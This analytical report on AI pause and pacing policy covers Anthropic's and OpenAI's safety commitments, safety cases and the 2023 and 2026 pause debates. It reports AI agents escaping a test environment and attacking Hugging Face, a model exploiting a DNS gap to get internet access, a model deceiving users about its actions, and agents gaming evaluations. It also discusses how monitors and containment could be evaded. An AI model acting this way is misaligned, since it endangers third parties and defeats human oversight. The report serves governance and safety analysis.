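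Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine, because the studies may share mistakes. Suppose three studies each support a method, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rest on the same false assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. In the study of ten alignment problems, Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked the agents for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but it might have missed cheating that it didn't recognise.

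In Leike's second scenario, this means Y > X is not enough. Humanity could spend X, get an unsafe method, and believe the search was over. Bowkis and colleagues point out that deploying a misaligned superintelligence could be the experiment that exposes the mistake. They leave open that automation could work, and want research on how to train AI systems to do well on tasks that people can't check reliably, for example by splitting those tasks into parts that people can check.

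### Whether the AI researchers would be safe to use

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early AIs doing this research may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance, but building them is more dangerous.

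Scher and colleagues add that the plan can work only if the AI researchers are aligned and really trying to help, or if they are misaligned but people can still get useful work out of them. They find both unlikely and think it would be hard to have justified confidence in either. On this view, the work of discovering a safe method includes producing an aligned AI researcher, so people would have to solve part of the problem before they could delegate the rest.

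The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives probably the best reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* An automated researcher only needs to match the best human experts, not be a superintelligence. Building a safe researcher is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. So if people could eventually align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build a safe automated researcher, which would speed up the rest of the work.

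Carlsmith also suggests that AI systems could first do a great deal of the alignment research that resembles ordinary science, with experiments that people can check. Much of this research could go towards better ways of evaluating research and detecting sabotage, which would then help people judge the more conceptual work. The study of ten alignment problems provides encouraging evidence for the first step. It is much less clear that the later steps would follow, because people would also need to check that the new evaluation tools work.

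The reply shows that an automated researcher is a sensible intermediate goal, but not that anyone can reach it. Carlsmith accepts that even a safe one might not be enough to solve alignment, and that the plan might fail simply because nobody allowed enough time or money for it. He therefore thinks restraint on capabilities remains extremely important.

Research-first plans and the draft treaty are therefore closer than their supporters might expect. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, which could do alignment research during a halt. Each 30-minute training run in the study of ten problems used roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP (an estimate from the chip's speed), thousands of times less than the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires approval. Inspectors would still have to distinguish alignment research from forbidden work on better training methods, and an agent searching for alignment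 methods could easily find better training methods, or the reverse.

The main disagreement is about what to do if today's models can't find a method. Someone following Leike's first scenario would build a somewhat more capable AI researcher and use the current one to help align it. MIRI would refuse, because the new system might be the first that people can't control. Anyone who builds it needs to decide beforehand what evidence would show that alignment has kept up with capability, and what to do with the new system if it hasn't.

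## Company policies that make further development depend on safeguards

A company can also leave the definition open. It can promise to develop more capable AI only while it has adequate safeguards, and let later evidence show whether alignment is merely expensive or nobody knows how to do it. Anthropic set out the reasoning for this early on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere "from very easy to impossible" and attaches a different plan to each part of the range:

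| Scenario | How hard safety is | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms and perhaps advise policymakers on wider risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and get others to use them |
| Near-pessimistic | Not defined | Help to direct collective effort into safety research, and halt AI progress in the meantime |
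| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe, and raise the alarm |

The optimistic and intermediate scenarios fit the cost definition, because developers can achieve safety if they work hard enough. The pessimistic scenario makes the alignment tax infinite rather than undefined, so it doesn't quite fit the method definition. The near-pessimistic scenario, which gets a single sentence, is closer to an undefined tax.

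Anthropic also warns that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until somebody builds very powerful AI. It concludes that it should act as though it may be in the pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence otherwise. On this view, a lack of such evidence is a reason to stop, even without proof that alignment is impossible.

### The 2023 promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic made this idea company policy in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risks acceptably low. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

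The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. In its post on the latest rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explains that it described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away. It introduced the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and found their cost reasonable. These are mainly security against model theft and filters that stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, so their cost is weak evidence of how much it would cost to align a superintelligence.

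The original policy therefore worked under either definition. It required Anthropic to commit the resources for the safeguards it needed and, if it didn't know which ones those were, to stop further development until it found out.

Before Anthropic dropped the promise, it loosened the test that models had to pass. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, because they might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. This is sensible while the tests are immature, but outsiders can check a test score much more easily than an argument.

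### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are still demanding. For instance, a company whose AI could do the work of a leading research team should make a strong argument that its models don't have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

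It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
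- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

There is no promise to delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless. This may well be the most likely situation, and a pause would be especially hard to sustain in it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

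Under the old rule, Anthropic had to ask whether its safeguards were good enough. It now also has to ask what would happen if it stopped and its competitors didn't. Suppose competitors create a 20% risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's next model would add two percentage points. If two points is too much, the old rule requires a pause. But suppose Anthropic's safety research and influence would also cut the competitors' risk to 17%. The total risk would then be 19% if Anthropic continued and 20% if it stopped, so continuing would look safer.

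These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends entirely on the three-point benefit. Measuring a company's good influence on its competitors is much harder than checking whether it has a safeguard, and the company has a financial interest in a high estimate of that influence.

The new conditions are also weakest if the method definition is right. If nobody knows how to align a highly capable model, and the model is too capable to contain in other ways, no company can honestly make a strong argument for its safety, so the promise that depends on careful competitors would never apply. Anthropic would have to delay only while it was clearly ahead. A six-month lead would therefore commit it to at most six months of delay, even if nobody had found a method by then.

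### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

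Another reason was political, as governments had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth. The remaining reason was that Anthropic might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The company cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

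These reasons involve different kinds of difficulty. The threat from competitors makes a safeguard too burdensome for one company, though perhaps not for an industry that shared the burden. The difficulty of securing models against the strongest hackers is closer to lacking a method, though RAND has an idea of who could help to supply one. The ambiguous tests are a problem under both definitions, because a company that can't tell how dangerous its model is doesn't know which safeguards it needs.

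In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, worries that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new transparency measures still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Even so, it thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow in practice.

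A more basic objection is that every company can reason the same way. If five companies each add four percentage points to a total risk of 20%, each can say that its share is small, and all five may continue. Pausing alone may also do some good. In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone made a catastrophe noticeably less likely. But Gan assumes that the developers are equally careful, so the result doesn't address Anthropic's fear of leaving development to companies with weaker protections.

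Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Instead, it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Reports on highly capable models also need an outside review if the public version leaves out important information.

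These measures help guard against bad arguments for continuing development, but they don't replace the promise to stop. Anthropic could publish a report that accurately describes an unacceptable risk and still go ahead.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which shows how such conditions work in practice.

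OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first pause. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

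The pause had two parts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until smaller ones had provided "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, reports that this run restarted on 28 August. The company hadn't said publicly how much evidence of alignment would be enough.

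The second pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access by exploiting a gap in the settings for DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An Associated Press report at the time linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It did so on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

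Both pauses have therefore ended, and the burden they imposed looks limited. OpenAI lost weeks of training and had to rebuild some of its systems. It estimates that the expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls this a severe "efficiency tax" and describes it as a fifth of a computing cluster. That overstates the overhead, because the 20% applies only to monitored activity. If half of a company's computing were used for monitored activity, the overhead would be 10% of the original total.

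But that 20% goes to monitoring a model that might be misaligned, not to aligning it, so it isn't an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". So the pauses were bounded delays, but they were also responses to a missing method. OpenAI had no way of reliably aligning its models to stay within their limits, so it strengthened the limits. This works only as long as the models can't get past them.

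OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of alignment problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it acted without asking the user's permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it seems to be treating the failure as fixable with more work. That may be right for a model of this kind.

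### Requiring a safety case before training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general condition, that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, which matters because both of OpenAI's incidents happened before release.

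The argument has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should track whether it can tell when they are testing it. They should also keep the model's written reasoning from the automated systems that grade it, since the model might otherwise learn to hide its intentions there.

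The approval process, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, is stricter than a form that the training team fills in for itself:

1. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
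3. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.
4. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. The Insider reports that by November, every task in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. A central system can also stop a model within 35 seconds. If this system fails, it blocks requests to the models.

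Unlike Anthropic's appendix, OpenAI's guidelines as reported have no exception for a close race. But OpenAI can change them, and its own executives hold all the vetoes. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that months before the agents escaped, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, and that the executives ignored them. A written veto might have helped, but only if somebody had been willing to use it to delay a release.

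OpenAI shares the competitive worry that led Anthropic to change its policy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause was costly and that the company didn't know whether others had comparable standards. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now propose common rules requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. The rules would also limit how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and the limit would relax as confidence in alignment grew. Common rules would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but the proposal doesn't say who would enforce them.

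The threshold might be hard to apply. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different companies' scores are difficult to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

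### Could the test reveal that no method exists?

A conditional policy doesn't need proof that no alignment method exists. If developers have to stop whenever they lack a convincing safety case, the lack of a method should be enough to stop them. But the test of a safety case has to reject arguments that are convincing but wrong. If the policy instead lets developers continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, testing has to find the danger in time, which is much harder in a world that looks safe until late.

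Safety cases that combine several kinds of protection have a particular weakness here. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned model has a 1% chance of escaping its test environment, and that monitoring misses 5% of escapes. The chance of an undetected escape is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.025%

A 0.025% chance that a model is misaligned, escapes and avoids detection looks quite safe, even if the company's alignment method works only half the time. If a more capable model could escape half the time and avoid detection half the time, the chance would be 12.5%, or 500 times higher, with no change in alignment. A company could therefore approve a series of sound safety cases and learn only at the end that it never had a reliable alignment method. It would help to require each safety case to state how safe the model would be if containment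 and monitoring failed. If the answer was weak, the company could still continue the current run, but it would have reason not to build a model it couldn't contain.

Evidence about alignment also becomes harder to trust as models improve. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to deceive people, so companies would have to consider whether the AI had manipulated much of the key evidence. Tracking whether a model recognises tests is a reasonable precaution, but a sufficiently capable model might hide that it recognises them.

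Trends may be more informative than a single passed test. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that continuing trouble with deception and flawed rewards would be evidence that alignment is hard, while methods that keep working as models grow would be evidence that it is easier. She recommends choosing the measures in advance and reassessing the chance of success as capabilities advance. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would be evidence that alignment is hard, although one bad model could simply result from a training mistake.

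Outsiders might judge such evidence more fairly than the company. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests or internal use have shown any attempts to do so, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the work but notes that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

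Even with a good test, a company needs a rule for what to do after repeated failures. It can respond to each failure by patching the problem and training again, as OpenAI plans to do with the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. That is the right response if the company has a method that will work given enough resources, but if it lacks one, the patches might only make the failures harder to see. Neither version 3.0 nor OpenAI's reported guidelines sets a number of failures, or a length of time without progress, after which the company would stop patching and conclude that it lacks a method.

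## The pause debates of 2023 and 2026: where the two sides meant different things

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held an AI Pause Debate Week. Will Aldred, who was following the debate, noticed that two groups with similar fears about AI wanted different kinds of slowdown. His impression from talking to people in or close to government was that they wanted every big lab to put some time, money and effort into safety (the "alignment tax"), with none skimping to get ahead. Alignment researchers, and policy researchers at organisations connected to effective altruism, were "not at all confident" that any viable amount of time, money or effort would produce safe AGI on the current path. They wanted governments to limit or stop AI development worldwide while researchers worked out how to align it.

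The government group seems to have been using the cost definition, and the researchers the method definition. But Aldred had talked to only about five policy people, called his account an oversimplification, and asked readers whether he was mistaken. "Viable" is also ambiguous, because the researchers' doubts would fit a prohibitive tax as well as an undefined one.

Someone replying on the forum suggested another explanation, that a sense of futility is common in government. An official might privately think that nobody knows how to align AI but ask only for the tax to be paid, because nothing stronger seems likely to pass.

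### Five kinds of pause

The debate posts are a better test than five conversations because their writers gave their reasons at length. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander found that participants couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, and he sorted their proposals into five kinds. The last column below is partly inferred from his descriptions.

| Proposal | When it would end | What it assumes about alignment |
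|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | After a fixed time, such as six months | A little more time helps |
| Surgical pause, just before AI becomes dangerous | When the leader's head start runs out | Research on advanced models pays off quickly |
| Regulatory pause | When a regulator is ready to examine new models | The regulator can tell safe models from dangerous ones |
| Total stop | No fixed date | AI might deceive the regulator, or be too dangerous even to test |
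| No pause | Never begins | Research is going well and needs better models |

The Future of Life Institute had requested the simple pause in an open letter that March, but the organisers of the debate couldn't find anyone to defend it. One objection was compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, companies can use several months of better hardware all at once, and AI might advance suddenly. This objection applies however hard alignment is.

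The length of a surgical pause doesn't depend on the difficulty of alignment either. Alexander thought that if China were two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years. That makes sense if two years of research would make AI much safer. But the West could also use up its lead and still not know how to build a safe system.

### What the debaters assumed about alignment

Nora Belrose wrote the most discussed case against pausing. She thought researchers already had methods that worked. A pause would stop further progress, she argued, because researchers could only test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, "which we can already align pretty well".

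She argued that alignment depends on feedback. People watch how a system behaves, choose a correction, and see whether it worked. She thought neural networks were unusually well suited to this because training can adjust every connection, whereas a parent can't adjust a child's brain directly. But researchers need capable models to practise on. They had none before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and she thought most of the theory they produced in those years was useless or misleading.

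Belrose and the supporters of a halt were therefore using the same definition. Both measured difficulty by how far people were from a working method, and Belrose thought they were close. What developers would have to give up to align AI hardly figured in the debate. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether people would get more than one try. Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure to be fatal. Belrose thought that was mainly a danger if AI advanced in sudden jumps, since otherwise people could use each generation of AI to help align a slightly more capable one.

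Some readers replied that a model might behave well only while people had power over it, which would make success with GPT-4 weak evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the debate did not resolve this. The same problem makes audits of current models a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) was more worried about a pause that nobody could end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He pointed out that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power.

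Barnett expected something similar with AI because he saw no way to "prove" that a new system was safe, since it might be hiding its intentions. He doubted that companies could provide such proof even in decades without an incredible breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work inside.

Although this sounds like a very pessimistic version of the method definition, Barnett was fairly optimistic about alignment. He thought GPT-4 already understood and acted on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and that things might well turn out fine by default. But he thought developers lacked a method of *proof*. They could have a cheap, reliable way to align AI and still be unable to show that it worked. A pause that could end only with proof would then go on indefinitely, even though alignment was easy under both definitions.

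An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab preferred a conditional pause. Developers would have to stop when a model showed a dangerous ability, for instance if it could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself without help, with 80% reliability. They could continue only after showing that the danger wouldn't arise. The researcher added that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change this view, because what matters is "whether pausing lets you do better than you otherwise would have done".

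That is the right comparison, but it is hard to make without some view of how difficult alignment is. A six-month pause does a lot of good if researchers need six more months of testing, but little if they need a discovery that is decades away. The researcher's indifference makes more sense for the conditional part of the policy because, as with Anthropic's original promise, people can agree to stop when a model is dangerous without agreeing on how long it will take to make it safe.

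That autumn, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave the clearest statement of the method definition. In *We're Not Ready*, he argued that protection against advanced AI would take both better information security, which might need years of work, and "alignment science breakthroughs that we can't put a timeline on". People roughly knew how to improve security, but alignment depended on discoveries that even decades of work might not produce.

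If everyone had shared his views, Karnofsky would have wanted a global pause on work to make AI more generally capable, including work on the chips and algorithms that contribute to this. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and begin again before anyone went beyond that point. He thought this cycle of pauses and small steps might reasonably last for decades.

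Yet Karnofsky spent his time promoting responsible scaling policies, the kind of conditional commitment that Anthropic had just made. He thought people who expected alignment to go well could support them too, which would allow a much larger coalition. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one reader wondered whether this had affected his conclusion.) So we can infer from his definition what he would have done with unlimited influence, but not what he campaigned for.

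Holly Elmore, who was leading protests in favour of a pause, wrote in an email that Astral Codex Ten published that campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause in which alignment research might succeed, or "during which we don't die if alignment isn't going to be possible". For Elmore, a pause could be worthwhile even if researchers learned nothing, a view that Belrose's argument doesn't address. She thought Alexander had taken continued AI development too much for granted.

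None of these writers treated alignment mainly as a cost that companies had to be forced to bear. That fits what Aldred wrote about researchers. He attributed the cost definition to people working in or near government, and the posts can't show whether he understood them correctly.

### Arguments about the pause itself

Many of the disagreements in 2023 had little to do with alignment. Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would cover only some countries and would not restrict chip research. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. She expected companies to use much of that gain as soon as the pause ended, possibly with disastrous results.

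Karnofsky wanted the pause to include hardware. He was unsure whether a "partial pause" without it would be good, partly because progress might be extraordinarily fast afterwards. So he and Belrose mostly agreed on this point. One appeared to be for pausing and the other against it because they were using the word for different policies.

David Manheim, who had argued for a pause, came to a similar conclusion about the whole debate. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents "were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting". But he also concluded that most of the remaining disagreements were about predictions, not values. People optimistic about alignment opposed pausing, while most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

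Other disagreements were about feasibility. Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and Manheim replied that more would have done so without treaties.

Matthew Barnett gave the most detailed argument that a long pause would fail. Using an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he suggested that people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. He calculated that even if an international ban raised chip prices by 1,000%, continued progress could offset the increase in about a decade. He concluded that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

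The anonymous researcher replied that governments could also ban hardware improvements and AI research, which seemed easier than building a police state. MIRI's draft treaty later took roughly this approach. Whether it would work depends on inspectors, chips and politics. Barnett's calculation would be just as worrying to someone who thought alignment was solved but careless developers refused to pay for the solution.

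### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

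The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, if necessary, but people misread even this carefully worded request. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the distinction between preparing to act and acting now was one reason so many people could sign. Another reason was the word "pacing", which doesn't have the associations of "pause" or "shutdown".

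The statement refers to buying time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", which people could want under either definition. It doesn't mention alignment. The signatories didn't agree on everything. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

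OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that companies might have to pace development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities. Anthropic also spoke of letting society prepare. This reason for slowing down doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. Even if every AI system does exactly what its developers want, people can still misuse it, so time to fix software and write laws is useful.

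### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July statement. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should now slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

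He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and they spent that time on alignment.

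This delay is bounded, whereas MIRI's draft treaty might stop progress for decades. Amodei wants researchers to use the time to learn things they don't yet know, so he isn't treating alignment as only a cost. But he expects one or two years of learning to make a large difference. In this report's terms, he thinks the discovery cost is finite, and small enough that a short delay would cover a good part of it.

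Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying their alignment risks to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria", but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In 2023, Belrose argued against a pause because researchers needed better models. Amodei accepts much the same premise, but uses it to argue for slowing down now that those models exist.

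Not everyone in 2023 thought the models were too weak for alignment researchers to learn much from. Karnofsky believed they could already learn a huge amount, and the few alignment researchers Alexander asked said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. If so, researchers could have made good use of an earlier delay too, even if Amodei is right that today's models are far more useful for this research.

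### The replies to Amodei

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay. The main opposition came from governments and was largely about power. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

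Amodei had given the newspaper some reason to think so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies. Agreeing on a definition of alignment difficulty would not have satisfied Trump or the *Global Times*, because either could accept that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and still distrust the other country's reasons for wanting to slow down.

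In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He still opposes stopping or pausing. He writes that it would be infeasible, and that it would be undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

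The next day, the forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take *many years* of slowdown. He doesn't think people are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

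### The same exchange with the definitions made explicit

Amodei says safe AI is possible, and Lifland says it needs much more time. Those claims are compatible, so it isn't obvious where they disagree. The table below restates their positions using the distinction between finding a method and committing the resources to apply it.

| Writer | Position restated |
|---|---|
| Amodei | People can find a method for aligning much more powerful AI. An extra year or two would cover enough of the discovery cost to reduce the risk greatly. Companies can afford the care that remains if they all slow down together. |
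| Lifland | People may be able to find such a method, but nobody has one yet. The discovery will probably take many years, even with AI doing some of the research. Nobody should build AI that could cause human extinction until people know how to do it safely. |

Both sides seem to think safe AI is possible. Lifland's plan is to wait until people know how to build it, so he presumably thinks they can learn. Even Yudkowsky thinks an aligned superintelligence is possible. If Amodei means that Anthropic would stop only if it concluded that safe AI is impossible, his promise to stop is weaker than it first appears, because it would not apply when safe AI is possible but nobody knows how to build it.

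They also disagree less about China than the word "pause" suggests. If China seemed determined to race no matter what, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as the US could without losing.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the discovery will take. Suppose researchers have a fixed chance of finding a method each year. If that chance is 50%, they have a 75% chance of success within two years and need just over three years to reach 90%. If it is 5%, they have only about a 10% chance within two years and need about 45 years to reach 90%. An extra year or two is therefore much more valuable in the first case.

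Lifland emphasizes an international deal because his estimate of the time needed is longer. He thinks the US lead over China is far shorter than the necessary slowdown, so the US can't provide enough time alone. If Amodei expects faster results, he could reasonably rely more on domestic action.

Amodei and Lifland may also be aiming for different levels of risk. Cutting a 20% risk of catastrophe to 5% would "greatly reduce" it, which is what Amodei hoped for in September, but would fall far short of Lifland's standard of high confidence. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because in Part 2 Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

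Another real disagreement is about what to do while nobody knows how long the discovery will take. Amodei would keep going, more slowly, unless he came to believe that safe AI was impossible, while Lifland would stop unless people knew how to build it. These rules conflict only while it is unclear whether safe AI is possible and how to build it. In 2023, Anthropic's position was closer to Lifland's, since the company said it should act as though the problem might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

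Amodei's best argument for continuing is that stopping has its own risks, particularly if less careful developers carry on. That is a good reason to want an agreement before a long pause, but a weaker objection to the verified international deal that Lifland wants most.

Amodei's proposals also might not provide even the extra year he asked for. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the initial period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

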